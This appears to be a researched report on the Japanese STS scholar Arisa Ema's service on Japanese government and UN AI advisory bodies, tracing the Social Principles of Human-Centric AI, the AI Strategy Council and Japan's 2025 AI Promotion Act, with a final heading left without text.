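# Arisa Ema's Service on Japanese and United Nations AI Advisory Bodies

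## Who Arisa Ema is and how AI advisory bodies work

Arisa Ema is a researcher at the University of Tokyo who works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Since 2016 she has sat on a series of Japanese government panels on artificial intelligence, and in 2023–2024 she was a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body). All of these are advisory bodies, which are groups of appointed experts that recommend policy to a government or international organisation but cannot make law.

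Ema earned all three of her degrees at the University of Tokyo. Her 2012 doctoral thesis was on security, privacy and public attitudes to surveillance technology, according to her CV, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*. In a magazine profile, University of Tokyo's *A “general health practitioner” of AI and society* (2020), she recalls winning a student prize in 2007 for an earlier paper on a system that monitored children with radio tags. After three years at Kyoto University, she returned to Tokyo in 2015. Since November 2023 she has been an associate professor at Tokyo College, one of the university's institutes for advanced study. She has also been a visiting researcher since 2017 at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, the AI centre of the national research institute RIKEN.

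Ema's move towards AI policy began with a controversy in 2014, when the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's leading association of AI researchers, published a cover that many readers found sexist. It showed a humanoid maid drawn as a young woman holding a broom. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, a critical history of the government's AI principles, credits Ema with successfully lobbying the society to set up an ethics committee. Ema claimed less in a 2020 interview with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada), saying that the committee followed the controversy and that she and some colleagues founded a separate study group on AI and society. One of Wright's two sources for the lobbying is a conference paper by Ema. The committee published ethical guidelines in 2017, which, as Wright points out, did not mention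 sexism or gender discrimination.

### An STS researcher among engineers and executives

Ema does not build AI systems, unlike many of the people she advises alongside. The AI Strategy Council, which the government set up in 2023, had eight members: Ema, one other university researcher, two engineering professors, three company heads and a lawyer, according to the Cabinet Office's official member list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*. The 16-member AI Strategy Expert Panel that followed in 2025 had a similar mix. The Cabinet Office's list for that panel, *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, includes seven members from companies, three lawyers or legal scholars and two engineering professors.

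In the magazine profile, Ema compared her job to that of a "general practitioner", who hears the problem first and then refers people to the right specialist in technology, law, policy or business. She added that STS has a critical side, pointing out underlying problems in society, and a practical side, pressing society to deal with them. She hoped to keep moving between the roles of outsider and insider.

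Under a research grant that ran from 2015 to 2017, according to the public grant database KAKEN, Ema's team built a platform for dialogue between computer scientists and scholars in the humanities and social sciences. It also surveyed AI researchers, policy specialists, science-fiction writers and members of the public about their values. *IEEE「倫理的に調和した設計」を用いた議論の場とコミュニティの設計* (Ema, Nagakura and Kudo, 2018), a conference paper about running such discussions, argues that the process of involving varied people matters as well as the content of the ethics. A government panel member who took this approach would ask, before drafting starts, who is missing from the discussion.

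A panel may not give such a member room to do this. Wright argues that Japanese policy treats ethics as an addition that follows technical work and eases public acceptance of technologies whose direction others have already set. Ema has made much the same criticism in her academic writing, so she almost certainly knew of the risk when she joined the advisory bodies.

### How a Japanese expert council works

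The clearest guide to the procedure is the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」の設置について* (2019), a single page of rules from February of that year. It set up the council behind the government's 2019 AI principles, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Other councils' procedures may differ in detail.

An advisory body starts with a parent body, in this case the AI Strategy Implementation Council, which adopted the rules and named the chair, vice chair and members in an annex. The rules do not provide for an open call or a vote. They also set the task, which was to work out basic principles, starting from the discussions of an earlier review council, and feed them into the national AI strategy.

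The Cabinet Office acts as secretariat, with help from the ministries concerned. The rules don't specify who writes the text. Members whom Wright interviewed described comparing and combining existing principles from abroad, and one of them had helped draft an earlier set for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Members and officials therefore seem to draft the text together, and because officials run the secretariat, they probably have a good deal of influence over what members see and react to. Meetings are open unless the chair decides otherwise. The chair publishes minutes or another suitable record of the proceedings, but may withhold all or part of it.

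Outsiders can either write to the council while it is still deliberating, as the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks did in May 2018, or comment on a draft during a public consultation, such as the one held on the Social Principles before their publication in March 2019. The consultation period can be very short. In June 2026 a business federation, the Japan Association of New Economy, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its draft AI Basic Plan. The federation accepted that this consultation was voluntary, but asked for about a month and noted that it had made the same complaint about an earlier set of AI guidelines.

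Finally, the council submits its proposal to a higher body. The Social Principles went to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of government ministers, and the government adopted them in its AI Strategy of June 2019. At each stage, people other than the expert members can change the text or decline to act on it.

### How the UN body differed

The Secretary-General convened the UN Advisory Body and appointed its members. The University of Tokyo's notice on Ema's selection, *Associate Professor EMA Arisa elected to the United Nations’ High-Level Advisory Body*, reports that 39 members were chosen from more than 1,800 nominees in 128 countries. There was no vote, although the word "elected" appears in the headline and in many biographies of Ema. Selection for a newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does involve a form of vote. The Secretary-General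 recommends 40 experts and the General Assembly approves them, as Jiji Press' *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI* reported in February 2026.

Members of the UN Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, taking no instructions from a government or an employer. Japanese councils are more mixed, and some seats seem to have belonged to organisations. When the council reviewing the Social Principles met on 2 October 2018, the members from NTT Data and NEC were absent and each company sent a colleague instead, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第６回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). A board member of the Japan Medical Association filled its seat that day, and a different board member appears on a later roster, the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023). Ema kept her seat when her university post changed, so it was probably personal in practice,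 although the 2019 rules do not address the point.

The UN Advisory Body was also further removed from decision-making. Its recommendations on international AI governance were meant to inform the Summit of the Future, a meeting of UN member states in September 2024, and only the states could decide what to do with them.

### Soft law and hard law

At most, such bodies write soft law, guidance that people and companies follow voluntarily. Hard law is binding legislation, which in Japan only the parliament can pass. For years, Japan's government deliberately kept its AI policy to soft law. In 2017, a conference under the internal affairs ministry published draft AI research and development guidelines, which it called "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law".

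The wording was abstract and voluntary partly to avoid burdening developers and partly so that people with different views on human control of AI could agree to it. One drafter told Wright that some computer scientists thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that they must.

Wright criticises the result as a set of universal principles with little concrete detail and no means of enforcement, amounting to "ethics-washing" on a national scale. The best reply is that soft law can spread where hard law cannot. All three of Wright's interviewees believed that the Japanese texts had influenced the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019. However, they were judging their own work, and the only other support Wright cites is a document from the same ministry conference.

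### What the evidence can show about one member

Proving that Ema held a seat is fairly easy, but establishing what she did in that role is much harder. A roster gives a name, a job title and sometimes a date. Minutes also list attendance, and the record of 2 October 2018 shows that Ema was present. But the Japanese government often publishes only summary minutes (*gijiyoshi*), which may list opinions without saying who gave them. A remark in these summaries about gender or public dialogue may sound like Ema but have come from someone else.

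Signed submissions are better evidence of who wanted what, and when. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見*, dated 7 May 2018, Preferred Networks told the council to specify which kind of system it meant by "AI" in each discussion, because the substance of the debate would change with the answer. Anyone can compare that request with the final principles, but even a close match would not prove that the letter caused the wording, since others may have asked for the same thing.

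Interviews can reveal what the official text leaves out. One member of the Social Principles council told Wright that most colleagues hesitated over a proposed ban on military AI, and that the council dropped it. But Wright interviewed only three experts, in 2021, and does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any of the remarks are Ema's. In a 2020 interview with APF Canada, Ema said that women made up only 13.8 per cent of the members who created the Social Principles. This is good evidence of her opinion, but it does not establish whether she raised the matter inside the council, or what happened if she did.

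The small number of people involved makes the problem worse. Wright notes that the same experts recur across Japan's AI ethics initiatives. For example, the rosters list at least three people who served with Ema on both the Social Principles council in April 2023 and the 2025 panel. Any of these people could have carried an idea from one body to the next.

### The seats

The fullest list of Ema's memberships is in an older version of her CV, whose latest entries date from 2024. It is broadly reliable, but some of its dates conflict with other sources. For instance, it lists one assistant professorship as ending in March 2020, while her Tokyo College profile gives 2021. It also lists her work for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, as starting in 2020, while the Ema Laboratory dates her role as an expert there to 2021–2024. The OECD's profile, *Arisa Ema*,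 lists her in one of its expert groups without giving dates.

In the table, a date with no end means that the CV gives none. It does not mean that the seat is still active.

| Body | Kind | Years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSAI ethics committee | Professional | 2015–2022 | Ema's CV; vice chair in 2019, per University of Tokyo |
| Conference toward AI Network Society (internal affairs ministry) | Japanese government | 2016 | Ema's CV; interview with APF Canada |
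| Advisory Board on AI and Human Society (Cabinet Office) | Japanese government | 2016–2017 | Ema's CV |
| IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee, co-chair | Professional | 2017–2018 | Ema's CV |
| Social Principles council and its 2018 forerunner (Cabinet Office) | Japanese government | 2018–2019, 2020– | Cabinet Office minutes, 2018; Cabinet Office roster, 2023 |
| AI Governance Study Group (internal affairs ministry) | Japanese government | 2018– | Ema's CV |
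| Japan Deep Learning Association, board | Professional | 2018– | Ema's CV |
| World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee on ethics and governance of AI and health | International | 2019–2021 | Ema's CV |
| GPAI working group on the Future of Work | International | 2020 or 2021–2024 | Ema's CV; Ema Laboratory |
| AI Promotion Council (justice ministry) | Japanese government | 2020– | Ema's CV |
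| AI Strategy Council | Japanese government | 2023–2025 | Cabinet Office roster |
| Study groups on guidelines for AI operators (economy ministry), intellectual property (Cabinet Office), online information and the metaverse (both internal affairs ministry) | Japanese government | 2023– | Ema's CV |
| UN Advisory Body | International | 2023–2024 | University of Tokyo notice |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), expert member | International | 2024– | Ema's CV |
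| AI Strategy Expert Panel | Japanese government | 2025– | Cabinet Office roster |
| OECD Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability | International | Undated | OECD profile, *Arisa Ema* |

Ema told APF Canada that she belonged to the committee behind the 2017 guidelines, but the ministry's member list for the 2016 conference (総務省, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*) does not include her among the main members. The conference also had subgroups, and membership in one of them would explain the discrepancy.

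Online biographies of Ema are unreliable on her current roles. Most reuse one paragraph, written in the present tense in about 2023. CCBT's *Ema Arisa* (2024), from a Tokyo arts centre, still listed her as a member of the UN Advisory Body in December 2024, after its term had ended. The speaker page for a 2025 event, Nobel Prize's *The Future of Life*, made the same error. WHO's *Professor Arisa Ema* also makes this error and omits her work for the WHO. In June 2026, Ema's own page presented her UN and AI Strategy Council seats as current and did not mention the panel she had joined in 2025.

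## The Cabinet Office panels of 2016–2019 and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The first Cabinet Office panel Ema served on was the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, which the government set up in May 2016. Its twelve members included the chair, Yuko Harayama, who also sat on the government's main science policy council. The board met six times and published its report in March 2017.

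The board limited itself to AI that already existed or would probably exist soon, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of its last meeting, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回）議事録* (2017). It aimed to set out the issues as different groups would see them, without trying to resolve them. Members chose four fields (transport, manufacturing, personal services and communication) and imagined near-future cases in each. They then considered the ethical, legal, social, economic, educational and research issues in each case. The first three categories come from ELSI, a term from human genome research for the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications. The secretariat put the cases in a table to find issues that recurred in several fields.

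In the ethics chapter of its draft report, the board warned that AI might steer people's feelings and behaviour without their noticing, although two members pointed out that advertising already did this. In the legal chapter, it called for clear liability for accidents, backed by insurance, and for weighing the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. In economics, the board expected AI to change people's tasks more than it eliminated their jobs. It feared that unemployment and labour shortages could occur together if workers' skills did not match the new tasks, and wanted schools to concentrate on abilities that AI lacked. The social chapter covered people's freedom to use AI or avoid it, and the research chapter covered ways to make AI's decisions traceable. In a separate box, written before large language models, the board judged that superintelligence was very unlikely to emerge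 from existing techniques and would not arrive for several decades.

None of this was policy. One member, Masazumi Wakatabe, asked for agreed proposals, but Harayama said it would be difficult at that stage to make specific recommendations to ministries. The draft ended by comparing the board's work to steering AI rather than braking it. The science minister promised to reflect the results in the government's 2017 innovation strategy.

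### Ema's part in the 2017 report

The minutes name every speaker, so they show directly what Ema contributed. At the last meeting, a secretariat official said that the economic chapter had a new passage, based on an opinion from Ema, about how AI could temporarily reduce efficiency while society worked out how to fit it with ethics, law and social practice. Ema then suggested that the report explain how the six sets of issues overlapped, which was why so many kinds of people needed to discuss them. She also raised filter bubbles, where services that show people what they want to see isolate them from one another.

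Other members' influence is visible too. Fumio Shimpo asked for a heading on big data to mention privacy as well as personal information, and the final report, *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書* (2017), uses his suggested phrase word for word. Shinya Ouchi complained that the social chapter separated the closely related chapters on economics and education, which are next to each other in the final report. Ema's point about overlap is harder to credit to one person, since Ouchi had made a similar point earlier in the meeting and Harayama had already agreed to address it.

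### Drafting the Social Principles

The review council for the Social Principles began work in May 2018 and met eight times, as Irikura (2019) reported in the magazine *Works*. Osamu Sudo, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired it. The vice chair was Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, who also led work on AI principles at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. In February 2019 the government replaced the review council with a formal council to complete the text.

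The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* lists 25 members of the formal council. Eleven of them held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. The others were mostly academics and heads of research institutes, along with a lawyer, a doctors' representative and the head of a group studying technology for older people. Ema's figure of 13.8 per cent women fits four women among 29 members, so she was probably counting a slightly different membership.

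The Cabinet Office's minutes for 6 November 2018, *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, show that officials had reorganised the outline of the principles since the previous meeting, cutting five basic ideas to three and adding dignity, which members had suggested. Members then asked for changes, some of which appear in the published text. The statistician Tomoyuki Higuchi objected to a line saying that data "may" contain bias, because all data does to some degree, and the final version treats bias as a fact. Sudo wanted to drop the claim that Japan would be first in the world to build an "AI-ready society", as he had just visited Estonia and officials there said they were ready already, but the final version kept that ambition.

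Ema attended this meeting but did not speak in the discussion of the three values or of the AI-ready society. She is not on the attendance list for the last review meeting, on 13 December, or for the formal council's meeting on 28 February 2019. She may have commented in writing, but the drafting minutes contain less evidence of her influence than the minutes of the 2016–2017 board.

The exact dates of the public consultation are hard to establish. An OECD database entry, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, gives 1 February 2019 as the start of consultation with business, academia, civil society and other groups. However, the entry seems to describe the council itself, so the public comment period may not have started on that date.

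### What the document contains

The council applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than defining AI as a particular technology, so Preferred Networks did not get the precision it had asked for in May 2018.

The Social Principles put three values first. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too heavily or letting others use it to control them. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers new businesses, narrower social disparities and action on problems such as climate change. Sudo told Irikura that the council chose the term "human-centric" to reject a "machine-centric" future. He said that schools train people to find the best answer to a set question, which AI does very well.

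The seven principles are meant for society as a whole, and especially for lawmakers and government agencies. Some of them also mention narrower groups.

| Principle | What it requires | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must respect constitutional and international rights; people decide how to use it | Those who develop, supply or use AI, who share responsibility for the results |
| Education and literacy | Equal access to teaching about AI, mathematics and data, including for working adults and older people | Policymakers, managers, developers and users |
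| Privacy | Personal data must not be used against people's freedom, dignity or equality; people have a real say over their data | Everyone who handles the data, including government |
| Security | Research and management of risks; no reliance on one or a few kinds of AI | Society in general |
| Fair competition | No unfair data collection or competition through a dominant position | Countries and companies with concentrated AI resources |
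| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination; suitable explanations and chances for dialogue | Nobody in particular |
| Innovation | Cooperation across borders and sectors; shared data and computing; fewer regulatory obstacles | Universities, research institutes, companies and government |

Under a short final part, developers and businesses should write their own principles and comply with them. Wright understates what was new in the document by describing it as essentially a merger of two earlier sets of guidelines from the internal affairs ministry. In November 2018 Susumu Hirano, a council member who had worked on the ministry's guidelines, advised colleagues to keep the part for developers brief and concentrate on the principles for society, which he considered new. Kitano agreed.

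### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and uses a model trained on its past hiring decisions to choose 200 people to interview. The model picks 140 men and 60 women. Irikura's feature lists several risks at this stage of hiring. The model may repeat old biases, judge applicants by the category they fall into, or infer facts they never disclosed, and the employer may be unable to explain the result.

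Under the principles, people are responsible for how they use AI, so the company cannot blame the model. Its managers should know that data can be biased, and the document lists three sources of bias: statistics, social conditions and malicious intent. The company should tell applicants that it is using AI, how it obtained and used the data, and how it checked the results. The security principle also matters if many employers buy the same product, because one flawed model could then keep an applicant out of a whole industry.

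The sixth principle rules out "unjustified" discrimination by gender, but whether the 140–60 split is acceptable remains open. The company could argue that its model predicts performance equally well for men and women. A critic could reply that the model learned from biased decisions and that the two groups should have similar chances of an interview. The principles do not specify which of these ideas of fairness applies or set a threshold for either.

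The principles also leave the applicant in a weak position. Explanations depend on the case, so a rejected woman has no clear right to learn why she failed, to appeal or to have a person review her application. The privacy principle gives her a say over her data but does not specify which inferences the company may draw from it. If a supplier provided the software, responsibility falls on the "appropriate stakeholders", and the two firms could argue about who that is. Firm answers would have to come from laws or more detailed rules.

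### Do principles without enforcement matter?

Wright quotes a general criticism of AI ethics principles by the scholar Luke Munn, who called them "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences. Wright goes further, objecting that the Social Principles present a society that transcends gender as a goal, though few of the people who wrote them were women. Wright also objects that the document calls for society to make itself ready for AI but does not address whether AI is ready for society.

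Sudo replied, in the 2019 interview with Irikura, that the council had provided criteria for the people who would write rules in fields as different as medicine, self-driving cars and defence, and had never set out to write the rules itself. He said every such rule would have to take account of matters such as privacy, security and fairness.

This is a reasonable account of what principles can do, but it depends on somebody writing the rules, which the government did to some extent. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a presentation by an economy ministry official (Iino, 2024), traces a line from the Social Principles through the ministries' guidelines of 2019 and 2022 to a combined set for businesses in April 2024. Japan's action plan on business and human rights, excerpted in *Japan – ICT and electronics sector*, also cites the principles as an existing measure. But the guidelines were voluntary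 too, and Japan had no general AI statute until the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The principles did shape later guidance, as Sudo said they would, but the critics were right about enforcement for most of that period.

### The OECD and the G20

The Social Principles appeared two months before the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which became the model for the G20's in June. Sudo told Irikura that the Japanese text had influenced the OECD, where the idea of human-centric AI was very well received. The first principle adopted by the G20 (2019) covers augmenting human capabilities, enhancing creativity and including underrepresented groups, all of which have close counterparts in the Japanese text.

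Judging by the November 2018 minutes, ideas travelled in both directions. Sudo and Hirano both belonged to the OECD's expert group, which had first met in September. Hirano reported that its chair and a senior official had thanked Japan for its contribution. At the same meeting, another member, Hinae Niori, noticed that the OECD was stressing trust in AI while the Japanese draft left it out. Sudo promised to add it, and the final text mentions trust several times. Cabinet Office officials also wanted to align with the European Union, which was drafting its own guidelines on almost the same timetable. Japan clearly helped shape the international principles, but it is hard to say which ideas were originally Japanese. Nothing in these records links Ema personally to the OECD or G20 texts.

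The council on the principles continued after 2019. Its April 2023 roster still listed Sudo as chair and Kitano as vice chair. Of the 24 people on that roster, 20, including Ema, had also been on the 2019 roster.

### What Ema said in public

Ema expressed more scepticism about AI outside the review council than appears in the Social Principles. In May 2018, the month the review council started, the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, published an interview with her about AI and robots in the workplace. She said that people in Japan used to say these technologies would solve the country's social problems, but that they also create new ones. The introduction to the Social Principles, by contrast, calls AI a key technology for rescuing society from its problems.

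She had taken a similar position on work. Ema and Hattori (2018) oversaw the English edition of a report on AI and employment. Staff of Japan's parliamentary library supported the Japanese version. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018), a summary from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, warns against unreasonable expectations of AI and against treating the boom as temporary.

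After the principles came out, Ema turned her attention to the people who had written them. She published the 13.8 per cent figure in a December 2019 blog post and repeated it to APF Canada the following year. The post's title, "Realizing Diversity, Inclusion, and Sustainability", includes two of the council's three values. She was thus holding the council to its own values while still a member.

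Ema made her sharpest criticism in *ELSI is Our Next Battlefield*, a 2021 paper with Koichi Mikami and two other colleagues. Wright drew on it for the complaint that Japanese policy treats ethics as an afterthought to technical work. In Wright's summary, Ema and her co-authors also warned that social scientists who take part risk serving the government's agenda when they should be questioning it, a risk Ema herself faced on the council.

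## The AI Strategy Council and Japan's AI law, 2023–2026

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, attended the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 11 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT and eight days before Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), show why the government wanted advice quickly. Kishida said that other countries were trying to balance promoting AI with regulating it, and that Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead in making common rules. Members also worried about Japan falling behind. One said that Japan had a 4.7 trillion yen deficit in information-related trade, and that cloud services alone could bring a deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen by 2030. Another argued that a country without its own large language models would be basing its safety rules on observations of a black box.

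Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. The other members were Ema, the engineering professor Yoshihiro Kawahara, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, the online disinformation researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi and three company heads. The company heads were Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. Kitano had been vice chair of the council that wrote the Social Principles.

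The council sat under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, the body of ministers that had received the Social Principles in 2019. It worked with the AI Strategy Team, a group of ministry officials led by Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister. Kishida told the team to do the detailed work and said the results should contribute to the government's main economic and innovation strategies.

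### The issues summary of May 2023

The council agreed its first document, the tentative summary of AI issues, at its second meeting on 26 May. Members discussed a draft with ministers for an hour, then spent two more hours settling the final wording among themselves, according to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Officials also influenced the text, because the members had worked on the draft with the AI Strategy Team.

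The summary covers the risks of AI, its use and Japan's capacity to develop it. It lists seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- misuse in schools, such as for homework
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The council checked existing law first and considered new measures only where it fell short. For example, a criminal who imitates a relative's voice to obtain money is already committing fraud under the Criminal Code. On copyright, the council asked the government to explain the current law and then have experts examine when training on copyrighted works unfairly harms their owners.

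The members also saw failing to use AI as a risk, because productivity could fall behind other countries' and foreign suppliers could cut off their services. They wanted the government to fund computing power and data, and to expect more transparency from the developers it supported. On regulation, they warned against treating hard law and soft law as an either/or choice. They did not propose an AI statute or rule one out.

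### Ema's paper

The council's minutes do not name speakers, so the best evidence of what Ema wanted at this stage is a short paper she submitted to the second meeting (document 2-1). It opens with a timeline of AI governance since 2016 that marks which items were hard law. Ema then asked whether generative AI raised any issues that existing principles did not cover. She argued that Japan had to build on earlier work to contribute to the international debate.

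She first suggested defining terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model", and considering text, images and other content separately. She then suggested that the council collect real cases and work out what was new. Ema noted that earlier principles, written with recognition and prediction systems in mind, had emphasised fairness, privacy, human oversight and transparency. With generative and conversational AI, she said, the emphasis had moved to copyright, disinformation and people's relationship with machines, including individual dignity, emotional manipulation and dependence.

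She also wanted to define what developers, service providers and users should each do, and to give them guides for assessing their own risks. She wanted plans for incidents, including remedies, to be part of the governance system from the start.

The finished summary matches Ema's paper in dividing responsibilities between developers, providers and users, but this is weak evidence of her influence because a draft already existed when her paper was put before the meeting. The differences from her paper are clearer. The summary does not include emotional manipulation or dependence among its seven risks, and it sets out no system of remedies for people harmed by AI. It covers bias by gender, race or region in one sentence, in the passage on disinformation.

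### From Hiroshima to the business guidelines

At the May summit, the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI. The council discussed the results on 7 November 2023, along with planned guidelines for Japanese businesses and ways to make sure companies followed such codes. Ema attended, according to the Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). She had joined the UN Advisory Body the month before.

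According to the council's review of its first year, the G7 leaders approved the final package on 6 December. It includes guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced systems. In May 2024 Japan launched a "Friends Group" to win support beyond the G7. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had 58 by November 2025.

The internal affairs and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. These voluntary guidelines apply the international rules to companies that develop, supply or use AI in Japan. Nine of their ten common principles match the Social Principles of 2019, if fairness, accountability and transparency are counted separately, and the tenth is safety. Ema's CV lists her on an economy ministry study group for guidelines of this kind, so she may have had more say there than in the council's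 short meetings.

### The turn to legislation

By spring 2024 the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act, and the United States required developers of the largest models to report to the government. At the council's meeting on 22 May, the AI Strategy Team gave it a paper on how Japan should approach AI regulation, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). Ema also attended the meeting. In July the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group under the council to consider whether Japan needed legislation.

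Matsuo also chaired the new group, and was the only one of its 14 members who sat on the AI Strategy Council. The others included Yuko Harayama, who had chaired Ema's first Cabinet Office panel, and Susumu Hirano, from the Social Principles council. Ema was not a member of the group, but she attended its joint meetings with the AI Strategy Council.

The study group heard from 15 witnesses in August and September 2024. Nine were companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Preferred Networks. The others included the city of Kobe and Osamu Sudo, who had chaired the Social Principles council. No trade union or creators' association testified. The only consumer representative was a member of the study group from an association of consumer advisers. Creators had some representation on the parent council through Sadoshima.

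### The interim report of February 2025

The two bodies discussed a draft of their interim report in December 2024 and agreed the report on 4 February 2025, after a public consultation. It cites a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current laws were enough to use AI safely, the lowest share of any country. Of the same respondents, 77 per cent said AI needed regulation.

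The report compares three kinds of rule. A law with penalties lets the state compel people to obey, but it may hold back innovation and takes time to write because it must clearly define what is punishable. Guidelines are quick to change and do less harm to innovation, but companies can ignore them. A law without penalties falls between the two. The report argues that even without penalties, writing companies' duties into statute puts some pressure on them, whether they are Japanese or foreign.

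The report adds that Japanese companies are generally thought to be so careful about compliance that strict rules could make them hesitate to develop new products. The members concluded that Japan should combine law with guidelines and regulate by law only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

This argument is weaker for foreign companies. The report notes that they supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and that their cooperation can be hard to obtain. Japan's culture of careful compliance is little evidence of how they will behave. The report also gives no example of a law without penalties that has changed companies' conduct.

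As in 2023, the members gave priority to existing law. A table in the report matches risks with the laws that already apply, such as product liability law for a self-driving car that malfunctions. The only risk without a listed law is that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks as well as a human). The members expected ministries to deal with medical devices, vehicles and infrastructure under the laws for those industries, and to consider new rules if those laws proved inadequate. They also doubted that regulation should be based on the computing power used in training, since some smaller models now performed very well.

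### What the AI Promotion Act took from the report

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. On 2 June, the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, told the council that the government had based the bill on the interim report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Ema is not on the attendance list for that meeting.

| Interim report | AI Promotion Act |
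|---|---|
| A stronger central body that can ask ministries to cooperate | An AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member |
| A national strategy for safe development and use | An AI Basic Plan |
| Government guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process | Government guidelines in line with international norms |
| Investigation of serious incidents, with advice to those involved and information for the public | Analysis of cases in which AI infringes people's rights, with guidance, advice and information for businesses |
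| Legal backing for requests to Japanese and foreign companies | A duty on businesses to cooperate with government measures, with no penalties |

If a foreign company's chatbot repeatedly gave people in Japan dangerous medical advice, the government could investigate, ask the company for information, advise it to fix the problem and warn the public. The company would have a legal duty to cooperate, but the Act provides no fine for refusing. Anyone harmed would have to rely on older laws, such as the general rules on civil liability, as would the job applicant rejected by a biased model. The interim report mentions unfair screening of applicants as a concern, but only asks the government to find out what is happening and consider a response. Ema's 2023 request for remedies therefore remained largely unmet.

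### The AI Strategy Expert Panel and the Basic Plan

All eight council members moved to the AI Strategy Expert Panel, which first met on 19 September 2025 with Matsuo again as chair. Five of the eight newcomers came from the AI Institutional Study Group. The panel's main job was to advise on the AI Basic Plan and the guidelines required by the Act. Its minutes summarise each member's remarks under their name, so Ema's views are much easier to follow from this point.

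At the first meeting, Ema asked the government to put the dignity of each individual into the plan. She said AI could help people become independent and stay connected to society, and ease labour shortages. But she said its designers had to avoid putting vulnerable people at a further disadvantage, because AI learns from existing data and social structures. She also wanted an open debate on military uses of AI, which the draft plan mentioned but Japan had not discussed enough.

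The government's slogan was to make Japan the world's easiest country for developing and using AI. Ema wanted to add the word "trustworthy". She thought Japan had earned international trust by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European emphasis on regulation, and that it should continue to do so.

The second meeting, on 4 November, was partly about numerical targets. Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, favoured them and suggested making 90 per cent of working documents readable by AI within two years. Ema warned that targets for AI use could lead organisations to adopt it just to raise the numbers. She preferred to count the practical examples that organisations shared with one another. Okada and two other members also warned that targets could become ends in themselves. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, wanted targets for safety too, including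 staffing and budget goals for Japan's AI Safety Institute.

Ema also objected to the word "counteroffensive" in the draft, which she thought foreigners could misunderstand. Harayama disliked the word too, because it made Japan sound as if it was catching up. Ema suggested "trustworthy AI" as the plan's consistent theme. The new AI minister, Kimi Onoda, had already used that term in opening the meeting, and the G7 had used it in 2023, so its presence in policy is poor evidence of Ema's influence.

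The minutes of the panel's 5 December meeting, its last before the government adopted the plan, do not list Ema as present. The Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by the following summer. According to a Cabinet Office discussion paper, she wanted it to include investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy. Working groups under the panel met on these subjects in February and March 2026.

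The government released a draft revision in June. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the draft highlighted the danger of cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) lists the plan's aims as faster adoption of AI agents, less dependence on particular suppliers or countries, and more reliable AI.

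Ema attended the panel's meeting of 26 June 2026 online, so she was still a member then and probably remained one in December.

### Is a law without penalties enough?

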